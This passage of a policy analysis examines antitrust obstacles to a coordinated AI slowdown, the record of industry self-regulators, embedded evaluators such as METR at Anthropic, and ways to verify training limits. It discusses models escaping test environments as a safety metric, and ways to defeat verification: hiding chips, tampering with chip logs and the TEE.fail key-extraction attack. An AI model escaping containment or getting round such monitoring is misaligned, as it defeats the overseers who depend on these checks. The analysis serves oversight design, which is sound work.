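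There is also little official guidance. AI Central reports that in December 2024 the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies began an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 but had not issued any when the newsletter appeared. In response, the research group ICLE suggested a market-share threshold of 25 per cent for research collaborations. Such thresholds suit ventures that leave out many competitors. A pacing pact needs nearly every leading developer to join, so a more effective pact is less likely to stay under the threshold.

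### Whether to grant an exemption

In September Amodei suggested that the government could mediate between developers, or issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety without taking part in them. By October, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026), AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Lehane, by contrast, thought the three companies didn't need a waiver to talk about safety. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because companies can probably discuss safety legally already but would probably need an exemption to agree to slow down.

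The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes Ferguson as saying, in what he stressed was a personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He has a good point about the combination, because a cartel that overcharges tends to attract newcomers who undercut it. If the exemption removed competition between the existing companies, regulation that keeps newcomers out would remove this check as well.

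Aidan Gomez of Cohere makes a related complaint, calling the leading American developers a cartel. In CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, he agrees that AI needs guardrails but asks who writes them and whose interests they protect. In a blog post quoted by the Indian Express, he wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" cannot write the rules. Cohere, as a competitor, and the companies asking for the waiver all have an interest in who writes them. George Stigler's work on regulatory capture suggests that rules often end up protecting established firms.

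In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. They propose instead to put a structure around the safety talks until Washington has better leadership. A structure could make the talks safer for outsiders, for example if officials attended and published a record. But it could not make an agreement to cap training lawful, so it would be enough only if developers could pace themselves without such an agreement.

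Other experts mostly want clearer guidance. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most contributors oppose a formal exemption, though at least one is open to it. One contributor says that industries have long used safety to justify standards that suppress competition. Another thinks the engineers' case arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety against competition, and adds that agencies lack the expertise to do so. A third wants the government to regulate AI in advance instead, arguing that the big developers have shown they will not avoid the risks by themselves.

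Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern, Mondaq reports. One of his predecessors, Jonathan Kanter, said genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return* (Phelan, Folio and Worth, 2026) reports that the department has also revived its business review letters, which tell companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described.

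Such a letter would be valuable for a shared test or a research project, but it would not stop anyone else from suing, and the *Buist* plaintiffs are private citizens. An agency's promise of leniency also depends on who is in office. If officials could withdraw it at will, they would have a new way to pressure developers, even though no law had given them power over AI.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, an older law, might provide firmer protection. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under those agreements. The attorney general must first find that a less restrictive arrangement would not serve the purpose. The agreements expire, and the companies have to keep records that officials can inspect. The Trump administration used this power in 2020 to coordinate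 medical supplies during the pandemic. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, which could cover AI cyberattacks. But Congress mainly wanted to increase production, so a court might not accept an agreement to limit AI development.

### How Europe draws the line

The European Union's rules are stricter in that Article 101 of the EU treaty expressly mentions agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though the three had not fixed prices. The rules are more flexible in that they allow some technical cooperation. The Commission told the three companies that some of theirs was acceptable, such as agreeing on quality standards for the cleaning fluid.

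The EU can pursue companies for collusion even if they have no formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that a Commission official said in March 2026 that evidence of concerted practices or exchanged information would be enough to pursue companies that collude through pricing algorithms. The same principle would apply to AI developers that told one another their training plans and then slowed down together.

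But Article 101 allows a restrictive agreement if it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition. The Commission's guidelines on environmental agreements count some benefits to society at large, provided that the beneficiaries and the customers are largely the same people. Most people at risk from dangerous AI may soon also be users of AI, so developers could try the same argument for safety. They would probably have more trouble with the last condition, because a pact among all the leading developers might leave little competition.

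### Telling a safety rule from a carve-up

No single feature turns a safety rule into a market-sharing agreement, but several together give a good indication:

| | Safety rule | Market-sharing agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | Open to any developer that meets published conditions | The founders choose who joins |
| **Rule-makers** | Mostly people with no stake in a developer | Competitors' employees |
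| **Subject** | Specific dangers | Prices, customers or launch dates |
| **Reasons** | Published for every decision | Known only to members |
| **Appeal** | Quick, to someone outside the industry | None, or to the founders |
| **Expiry** | Ends unless new evidence justifies renewal | Continues until members object |
| **Burden** | Falls on members' own best models | Falls mainly on newcomers |

A safety body can have open membership and still be used to block a competitor's product. In 1980 the US National Fire Protection Association considered whether its electrical code should allow plastic pipes for wiring. Because membership was open, makers of steel pipe were able to sign up 230 new members to vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that their campaign was not lobbying protected from antitrust law. Independent rule-makers would have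 been a better safeguard than open membership alone.

Other safeguards against a cartel conflict with safety. Secret tests like those Hassabis wants are harder to game, but a developer needs to know why its model failed in order to appeal. The body could describe the danger publicly and show the test itself only to an independent judge. Expiry dates can also reduce safety if developers spend the last months of the agreement preparing to race.

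Burden is the hardest of the seven to fake. A rule that delays its authors' next models by three months burdens them, whereas one that only adds expensive paperwork may mainly hurt smaller rivals. Even so, companies can profit from restraining themselves if they all do it together, as in the example of the four developers that halve their training budgets. Those developers would look more sincere if they spent the savings on safety research.

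If the judge dismisses *Buist* because the executives' statements do not amount to an agreement, the ruling will not settle whether a real cap on training is legal. The companies could find out more by asking the Justice Department to review two plans, one for a common test and one for the same test plus a cap. The answers would show which of the plans, if either, the department would accept, but only Congress could eliminate the risk of private lawsuits.

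An outside auditor could check whether a lawful safety body was behaving like a cartel by removing the developers' names from a sample of models, having a second team test them, and comparing the verdicts with the body's own. If the body had rejected newcomers' models that the second team passed, but rarely did this to its founders' models, that would be strong evidence of a cartel. Prices and training budgets would show whether the members were also profiting from the slowdown.

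## How self-regulating bodies have behaved in other industries

A safety body can fail without behaving like a cartel, by ignoring breaches or punishing members unfairly. No AI body has operated long enough to show whether it would do either. In the United States, nuclear power, chemicals and stockbroking have each had a self-regulating body for decades. In all three industries, members understood their work better than the government did, but the bodies had different powers and got different results.

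### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission called for stricter government rules, but also told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) was the first in-depth account of what followed, which he considered a surprising success. The title refers to the utilities, which had mostly kept to themselves before the accident but now knew that a meltdown at the worst-run plant in the country could turn the public against them all.

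By 2010 INPO was inspecting 66 sites, which 26 utilities operated, about every two years. An inspection worked like this:

1. About 20 inspectors studied data from the plant and then spent two weeks there. A third of them were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only.
2. They watched the operators at work and in a simulator, and looked at maintenance, training and attitudes to safety. INPO discouraged checklists, which it thought would encourage people to tick boxes.
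3. INPO graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Only the utility's chief executive and the site's managers received the report, and the utility had to say how it would fix the problems.
4. Once a year, INPO's president told the 26 chief executives every site's grade in a private room. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot.

INPO cannot fine a utility or close a plant. Besides embarrassment, its main penalty comes through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the utilities jointly own, which charges less for sites with good INPO grades. The insurer also requires any utility that leaves INPO to show it has equally good oversight elsewhere, and by 2010 no utility had tried.

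The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the public backstop. It licenses reactors and can shut them down. It does its own inspections, meets INPO four times a year to discuss trends, and hears from INPO about serious problems at particular plants. The two bodies still work closely and jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

Emergency shutdowns at US nuclear plants became much rarer after the 1980s, and workers' collective exposure to radiation fell to about a sixth of its earlier level. It is hard to know how much the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) contributed, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident, and every utility joined INPO, which left no non-members for comparison.

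Self-regulation in the nuclear industry has also failed. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the cooling water. The industry's own oversight body, INPO, and the federal regulator, the NRC, had both inspected the plant for years without finding the damage.

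### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

INPO's reputation for toughness comes largely from Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania that the Philadelphia Electric Company operated. Documents from the time suggest that INPO's influence came mostly after the plant's shutdown in 1987, although some accounts credit INPO's warnings with causing the shutdown.

In January 1988, Zack Pate, president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), described INPO's dealings with the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in a letter to the board of the company that ran it. INPO's inspectors had noticed declining performance in December 1984, and a year later they gave the plant a 5, the lowest grade. Pate wrote to the company's chief executive and met him privately, and INPO sent another team to check on progress. The grade rose to 4 in late 1986. The plant kept running until 31 March 1987, about 15 months after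 the inspection that earned it a 5.

The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The reports came from six engineers whom the company had hired from General Electric to make the operators more professional. They told the company's managers first, then went to the NRC when nothing changed. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) confirms that the NRC validated the information in its own investigation before issuing the order. The NRC's senior officials had been worried about the plant since at least June 1986, so INPO was not the only one giving warnings.

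INPO became tougher once the plant had closed. The company blamed its operators, but Pate blamed its senior managers. In December 1987 the company refused to let INPO see its internal investigation, and gave way only after Pate insisted. The interviews included allegations of video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and of everyone there being asleep on one occasion. Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and asked the company to show his letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

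The company's president forwarded it to the NRC on 29 January. In his covering letter, Austin (1988) accepted responsibility but said that he and his colleagues believed Pate had raised no new substantive issues. He resigned five days later, according to the nuclear safety campaign group TMIA (2019). In its next assessment, the NRC wrote that the company had produced a comprehensive response only after "considerable prodding by the NRC and other outside organizations". The NRC also imposed what was then its largest fine on a utility (NRC, 1988).

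INPO confronted one of its own members and helped remove the people in charge, but it was able to do this when the plant was already shut and the company needed the NRC's permission to restart. While the plant was running, INPO sent letters, and people living nearby had no way to learn that the plant had the worst possible grade. Confidentiality probably makes utilities more candid with inspectors, but here it also spared the company public pressure.

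### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry as a whole fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded by making its members adopt a programme called Responsible Care.

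The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have certain procedures but did not specify what the procedures had to achieve. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could choose by how much, and might comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress every year and sent the results to the association. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but never did.

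King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this was enough. They compared members with non-members across 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996, using the reports that American law requires factories to file on their releases of certain toxic chemicals.

They weighted chemicals by toxicity, then estimated what a typical plant of each size and type would release each year. A plant that released 130 units when similar plants released 100 counted as dirtier than expected. If it released 110 a year later and the norm was still 100, it had improved. Each firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

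Dirtier firms were more likely to belong to the programme, possibly because they had the most to gain from its good name, though members may also have reported their releases more honestly. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half, but only non-members improved faster after the programme began than before.

When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, to remove lasting differences between firms, the gap between members' and non-members' rates of improvement was no longer statistically significant. This test could estimate the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left Responsible Care during the period, and few did. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed that improvement.

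A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found a larger harmful effect. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. The study covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to correct for the kinds of firm that choose to join.

The same two economists reached a very different conclusion about accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. Matching members with similar non-members gave a smaller but still worthwhile reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

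The apparent contradiction between these results may come from who bears the harm. An explosion wrecks a company's own plant and may kill its workers, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. A code without penalties may have helped companies do what was already in their interest. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in 2026 fit this pattern, since most dealt with faults that would also have hurt the companies.

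### Adding auditors

The association later made its members hire independent auditors. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) explains why. By 2002 laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988, so outsiders could no longer tell much about a company from its membership. The audits started in 2005. Accredited firms now visit each company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years.

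Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared emissions from 821 plants, inside and outside the programme, before and after this change and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. The audits may have had benefits that were too small or too uneven to show up in these samples.

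The most likely explanation for the disappointing results is that auditors check whether a company has a system for setting environmental goals and measuring progress, but the company doesn't have to meet any particular level of emissions. Auditors under the White House Accord similarly assess whether a developer's controls work as the developer intended. The chemical industry's experience suggests that these audits will not make models much safer unless somebody also sets a standard for the controls.

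Nearly 1,200 plants now undergo these audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), and members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. Without figures for non-members, it is impossible to tell whether the programme contributed to this reduction.

### Nasdaq's dealers and their regulator

Stockbrokers have a much stronger body. A 1938 law let associations of brokers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission and discipline their members. The National Association of Securities Dealers registered in 1939. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA, which most proposals for an AI standards body use as their model.

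FINRA writes rules, examines firms, holds hearings, and imposes fines and expulsions under the SEC's supervision. Because membership is compulsory, expulsion usually ends a firm's business. FINRA expels at least a few firms in most years. Its predecessor also had strong powers but did not use them against its most influential members.

NASD both owned and policed the Nasdaq stock market. Dealers there made money from the spread, the difference between the price at which they bought shares and the slightly higher price at which they sold them. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. For 70 of them, dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as $20⅛, so the spread was nearly always at least 25 cents. With a 25-cent spread, an investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at the same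 quotes lost $250 to the dealers, compared with $125 if the spread had been one eighth.

Newspapers reported the finding in May 1994. Within a day or two, dealers in Microsoft and several other stocks were using odd eighths, and the spreads on those stocks fell by almost half.

In August 1996 the SEC reported that NASD had known enough about the dealers' habit to investigate it properly but had not done so. NASD had also been lax with dealers who reported trades late or refused to honour their own quotes, while pursuing small firms whose rapid trading cost those dealers money. The SEC concluded that the dealers had too much influence over their regulator, which is consistent with George Stigler's theory of regulatory capture.

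NASD moved enforcement into a separate subsidiary, gave people from outside the industry a majority on its board, and agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. The SEC required dealers to display better prices when customers offered them, and spreads fell by about another 30 per cent after this rule began to take effect in 1997. Dealers paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits.

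Public oversight eventually worked, but slowly. Two economists found the problem by studying price records, although the SEC had supervised NASD for more than 50 years and had far greater powers than they did. An AI body with a federal supervisor could fail in the same way, especially if outsiders had no data to study.

FINRA now publishes a disciplinary record for every broker, which lets researchers check its results. In a 2019 study, Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used these records to show that 7 per cent of financial advisers had a history of misconduct. About half of the advisers caught misbehaving lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those found another job in the industry within a year. Even a body with severe penalties may not use them often enough to keep offenders out.

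### Alpine's expulsion

A self-regulating body can also fail by punishing a member without adequate supervision. Alpine Securities, a brokerage, accused FINRA of this. According to Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, FINRA sanctioned the firm in 2022 and ordered it to stop breaking FINRA's rules. Alpine responded by suing, arguing that FINRA's whole structure was unconstitutional. FINRA then accused Alpine of violating the order and used a fast procedure to try to expel it. Alpine could ask the SEC to review an expulsion, but the expulsion would take effect before the SEC decided.

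A federal appeals court ruled for Alpine on this point in November 2024. It relied on the private nondelegation doctrine, under which a private body may use government power only if a public agency supervises it. Stradley's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* explains that FINRA may not expel a firm through the fast procedure until the SEC has fully reviewed the decision or the deadline for requesting a review has passed. Expulsion would have caused irreparable harm, because it would have shut Alpine out of "the entire securities industry", as the court put it (quoted in Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality*, 2024), and a later victory at the SEC could not have brought back the customers it had lost.

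Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024) reports that the judges were unanimous about the expulsion but divided over FINRA's wider authority. The majority left the larger constitutional questions undecided. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025, leaving FINRA's structure intact for now, according to Carlton Fields' *US Supreme Court Denies Alpine's Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement*. FindKnowDo's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to FINRA Powers* reports that FINRA has since proposed a rule to delay expulsions, and other sanctions with similar effects, until the SEC has reviewed them or the firm has waived its right to review.

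Under this ruling, if a law barred AI developers from the American market whenever a private body failed their models, a court might well require a federal agency to review the body's decision first. The body's most powerful penalty may therefore also be its slowest. A voluntary body would be less likely to be constrained by this doctrine, because it would not be using the government's power, but developers could leave it.

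### Where AI developers stand

The three industries differ in five ways that probably affect how well self-regulation works:

| | INPO | Responsible Care | NASD and FINRA | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | 26 utilities in 2010 | 130 firms in 1990, 160 in 1996 | More than 3,000 firms today | A handful of developers |
| **Shared reputation** | Very strong | Strong | Moderate | Growing, but some developers sell themselves as safer than the rest |
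| **Visibility of breaches** | High for inspectors, low for the public | High for emissions, low for conduct under the codes | High where trades leave records | Low during training and internal use |
| **Cost of expulsion** | Possible loss of insurance | Loss of a trade association's services | Exclusion from the industry | None, because no body can expel anyone |
| **Public backstop** | The NRC can shut a plant | Agencies enforce pollution laws but not the codes | The SEC approves rules and reviews penalties | The EU can restrict access to its market, but the US has no licensing agency |

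AI developers most resemble the nuclear utilities in how few of them there are. Their chief executives could all meet in one room and would know at once whose grade was bad. They could also afford good inspectors. INPO had about 400 employees in 2010 and paid them as well as the industry did. An AI body with 400 employees at $1 million each would cost $400 million a year, or about 0.6 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its August rate.

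Nasdaq's leading dealers were also few, but they behaved badly because they shared an interest in wide spreads. The utilities had more reason to keep one another safe and less reason to keep secrets. King and Lenox point out that regulation limited competition between them, so an engineer on loan from one utility could inspect another's plant without helping their own employer take its customers. But an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would see how a competitor's next model worked. An AI body could instead hire permanent staff and restrict what they do in later jobs, but companies would then lose some of the chance to learn from one another that made INPO useful.

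A shared reputation explains why companies set up self-regulating bodies better than it explains whether those bodies work. Jennifer Nash observes that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or the government distrusts. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) notes that the costs of failure often fall on the whole industry rather than on individual firms, which tempts each firm to leave the work to the others. King and Lenox add that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what people think without changing what its members do. The attack on Hugging Face made trouble for OpenAI's competitors too, so AI companies now have a shared reputation to protect, but they could try to protect it with advertising rather than by changing their practices.

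Outsiders uncovered much of the misconduct in all three industries. Contractors reported the sleeping reactor operators, two economists noticed the missing odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq, and researchers used a compulsory public register of emissions to test Responsible Care. Frontier AI has no comparable register. California requires developers to report some serious incidents to the state, but nobody publishes how often each developer's models escape from test environments, or how much checking it does before using a model internally. Publishing these figures might improve an AI self-regulatory body more than adding another seat to its board.

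AI most resembles the early Responsible Care programme in terms of expulsion and the backstop. Developers that stay out of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would lose very little. Insurance might eventually make membership valuable, as it does for nuclear plants, but reactor owners, unlike AI developers, have to carry insurance. Membership would also be more valuable if large business customers bought only from members, though this could be used to keep newcomers out.

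Having a public agency behind the industry's code seems to matter most. Rees, quoted by King and Lenox, called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Utilities cooperated with INPO partly because the alternative was an agency that could close their plants. In Tuck's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King similarly says that programmes that work discipline their members with pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, check compliance impartially, and have a forum for changing the rules. Three industries are too few to prove any of this, and they differ in many other ways. Still, the industry without a public agency behind its code has the weakest results, and NASD's failures show that having an agency is not enough.

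### Testing an AI body

King and Lenox's method would also work on a self-regulating body for AI developers. Suppose that after the body is set up, the number of times members' models escape from their test environments falls from 8 a year per developer to 4, while the number at non-members falls from 8 to 5. The body might then deserve credit for 1 fewer escape a year per developer, rather than 4.

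With only three members, chance matters as well. Three developers with 8 escapes each a year would have 24 in total. If nothing had changed and escapes occurred independently, the total would drop to 12 or fewer only about once in 200 years. A fall of that size would be convincing evidence that something had improved, but we would still need the comparison with non-members to show what had caused it. We could learn almost nothing about catastrophes this way. If each developer had one every 20 years on average, the three together would have one about every seven years, and it would take decades to notice that the body had halved the rate.

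Outsiders should count escapes as well as members, because a body that made developers look harder for escapes would find more of them, and its members would seem to be getting worse. Cloud companies, victims and surprise inspections could provide an independent count. If the body's count rose while the independent count fell, its members would probably be getting safer and more honest.

To judge whether the body could enforce its rules against its founders, researchers would need more than figures on escapes. They would also need to know how long it took to tell a regulator and the public after a founder failed an inspection, and whether it gave newcomers the same amount of time to fix their faults. INPO's inspectors gave Peach Bottom their worst grade in December 1985, and INPO's president asked the plant's operator to show his full criticism to the regulator in January 1988. AI developers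 can release several generations of models in two years.

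## Whether verification can replace a common authority

INPO could inspect Peach Bottom but had no power to shut it down. AI developers might not need an authority with that power if they are in an assurance game, because good evidence about one another could take its place. Verification is meant to provide that evidence by letting developers show that they have kept a rule without asking others to take their word for it.

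### What a clean inspection is worth

Suppose a developer thinks its rival is equally likely to be keeping a training limit or secretly breaking it. Suppose also that an inspection catches 80 per cent of breaches and wrongly accuses an honest developer 5 per cent of the time. A clean result then raises the developer's confidence in its rival from 50 to 83 per cent, well above the 67 per cent that one developer in the assurance game needed before it would hold back. To reassure the developer that needed 91 per cent, an inspection would have to catch about 90 per cent of breaches.

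False alarms cause more trouble. If each monthly inspection independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accusing an honest company, the company has a 46 per cent chance of being wrongly accused at least once in a year. It will deny the charge, just as a guilty company would, and its rival may welcome an excuse to race. Better instruments make these disputes rarer, but somebody still has to decide who is right.

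Verification does not supply a penalty either. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer is tempted to race even when it is certain that its rival is holding back. The rival can retaliate by racing too, but in the earlier calculation of detection delays, retaliation deterred cheating only if it came within about six months. Verification therefore provides one of the five powers, monitoring, and makes another, judging, easier.

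### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators can check things that no instrument measures, such as whether managers ignored a warning. METR was doing some of this work before the promises of September 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. Amodei's plan also gave evaluators a lasting presence inside the company and a right to publish key findings "without editorial control".

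Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published because they feared evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. The talks also covered having company staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions.

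Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the redacted information.

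Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest. It is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. The problem with Accenture, a consultancy, is its business ties to Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluations and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company with which they do other significant business.

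OpenAI has disclosed less about its arrangements. It told Reuters that it did not want approval rights over whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. In October it said it was finalising contracts and would announce details within weeks, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had just dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Either way, staff who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less.

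Zvi Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that the promise of employee-like access has "not entirely survived contact with reality", because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to protect. The exclusion of model architecture from that access supports his point, since a change in architecture could explain a sudden jump in ability. But many employees do not see everything either, and METR's right to publish without the company's consent is an improvement over a contract that requires it.

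A report that METR published in November shows how hard it is to turn access into evidence that rivals can use. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. (He added that the study was separate from the embedded evaluators and had begun well before them.)

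McCandlish's reason is good, but it means that the evidence most likely to convince a rival is often what a developer most wants to keep from it. OpenAI and Google have only METR's word for what was redacted. If they accept it, METR has become a common authority on the facts, though it cannot give orders.

Even evaluators with full access to a model can be wrong about what it will do. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research says it is very hard to draw conclusions from a test beyond the setting of that test. This matters most for capability thresholds, because evaluators have to forecast how a model will behave outside the test, which they don't have to do for a limit on the size of training runs.

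### Counting chips

A large training run needs many chips for a long time. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ in practice. At the lower rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 100 days on 29,000 chips. Compute accounting tracks where the chips are and how many hours they run. Inspectors can check the developer's declarations against the chipmaker's sales, the electricity bill and their own count of the chips in the building, without seeing the developer's code, data or model weights.

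If a count of chips can be wrong by 5 per cent, a developer with 100,000 chips could hide 5,000 of them and use them to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 19 months. An electricity meter cannot show whether a chip is training a new model or answering customers. A fixed limit on computing power also gets weaker with time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer two years from now could stay within the limit and train a model that would take eight times the limit today.

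Counting equipment is the most mature verification technique, but nobody keeps a full register of AI chips, and smugglers have moved some across borders. Whoever kept a register would know the size and location of every rival's data centres, and that information would be as useful to a saboteur as to a regulator.

### Logs and locks inside the chip

Chips could keep records of their own work. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model, Yonadav Shavit described how this could work:

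1. Each chip occasionally stores a short fingerprint of the model weights it is working on. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the fingerprint.
2. The developer keeps a full record of every training run.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their fingerprints.
4. The developer shows which declared run each fingerprint came from, and a computer that both sides trust repeats a small part of the run to check.

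Random sampling lets inspectors check only a small fraction of a country's chips. If a country has a million chips and 1 per cent of them took part in a secret run, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those chips. If only 0.1 per cent took part, inspectors need a sample of 3,000 for the same chance. They will miss chips that were never registered and chips whose owner has tampered with the log.

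A simpler mechanism checks where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a built-in secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The chip's owner can make it seem further away by delaying the reply, but not nearer. Nvidia had built optional software for locating its chips by the end of 2025.

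All these methods are vulnerable because the developer owns the building that houses the hardware. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses less than $1,000 of equipment to extract the keys that some secure server processors use to prove they are genuine. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a cheating developer has. Seals, cameras and surprise visits would make tampering riskier, and designers have proposed tamper-proof enclosures, but nobody has shown that these enclosures would withstand a determined government.

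Who holds the signing keys matters as much as how the chip is engineered. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in chips made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chips had any. If the US government accepts a chip because an American company holds the keys, the Chinese government is unlikely to accept it.

### Proving a training run without revealing it

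A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that a model came from a training run of a certain length on certain data, while keeping both the data and the model to itself. A rival can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

Such proofs are still far too slow. Kaizen, a system published by Abbaszadeh and colleagues in 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a network with 10 million parameters. A graphics card completes the step itself in a fraction of a second, and frontier models are many thousands of times larger.

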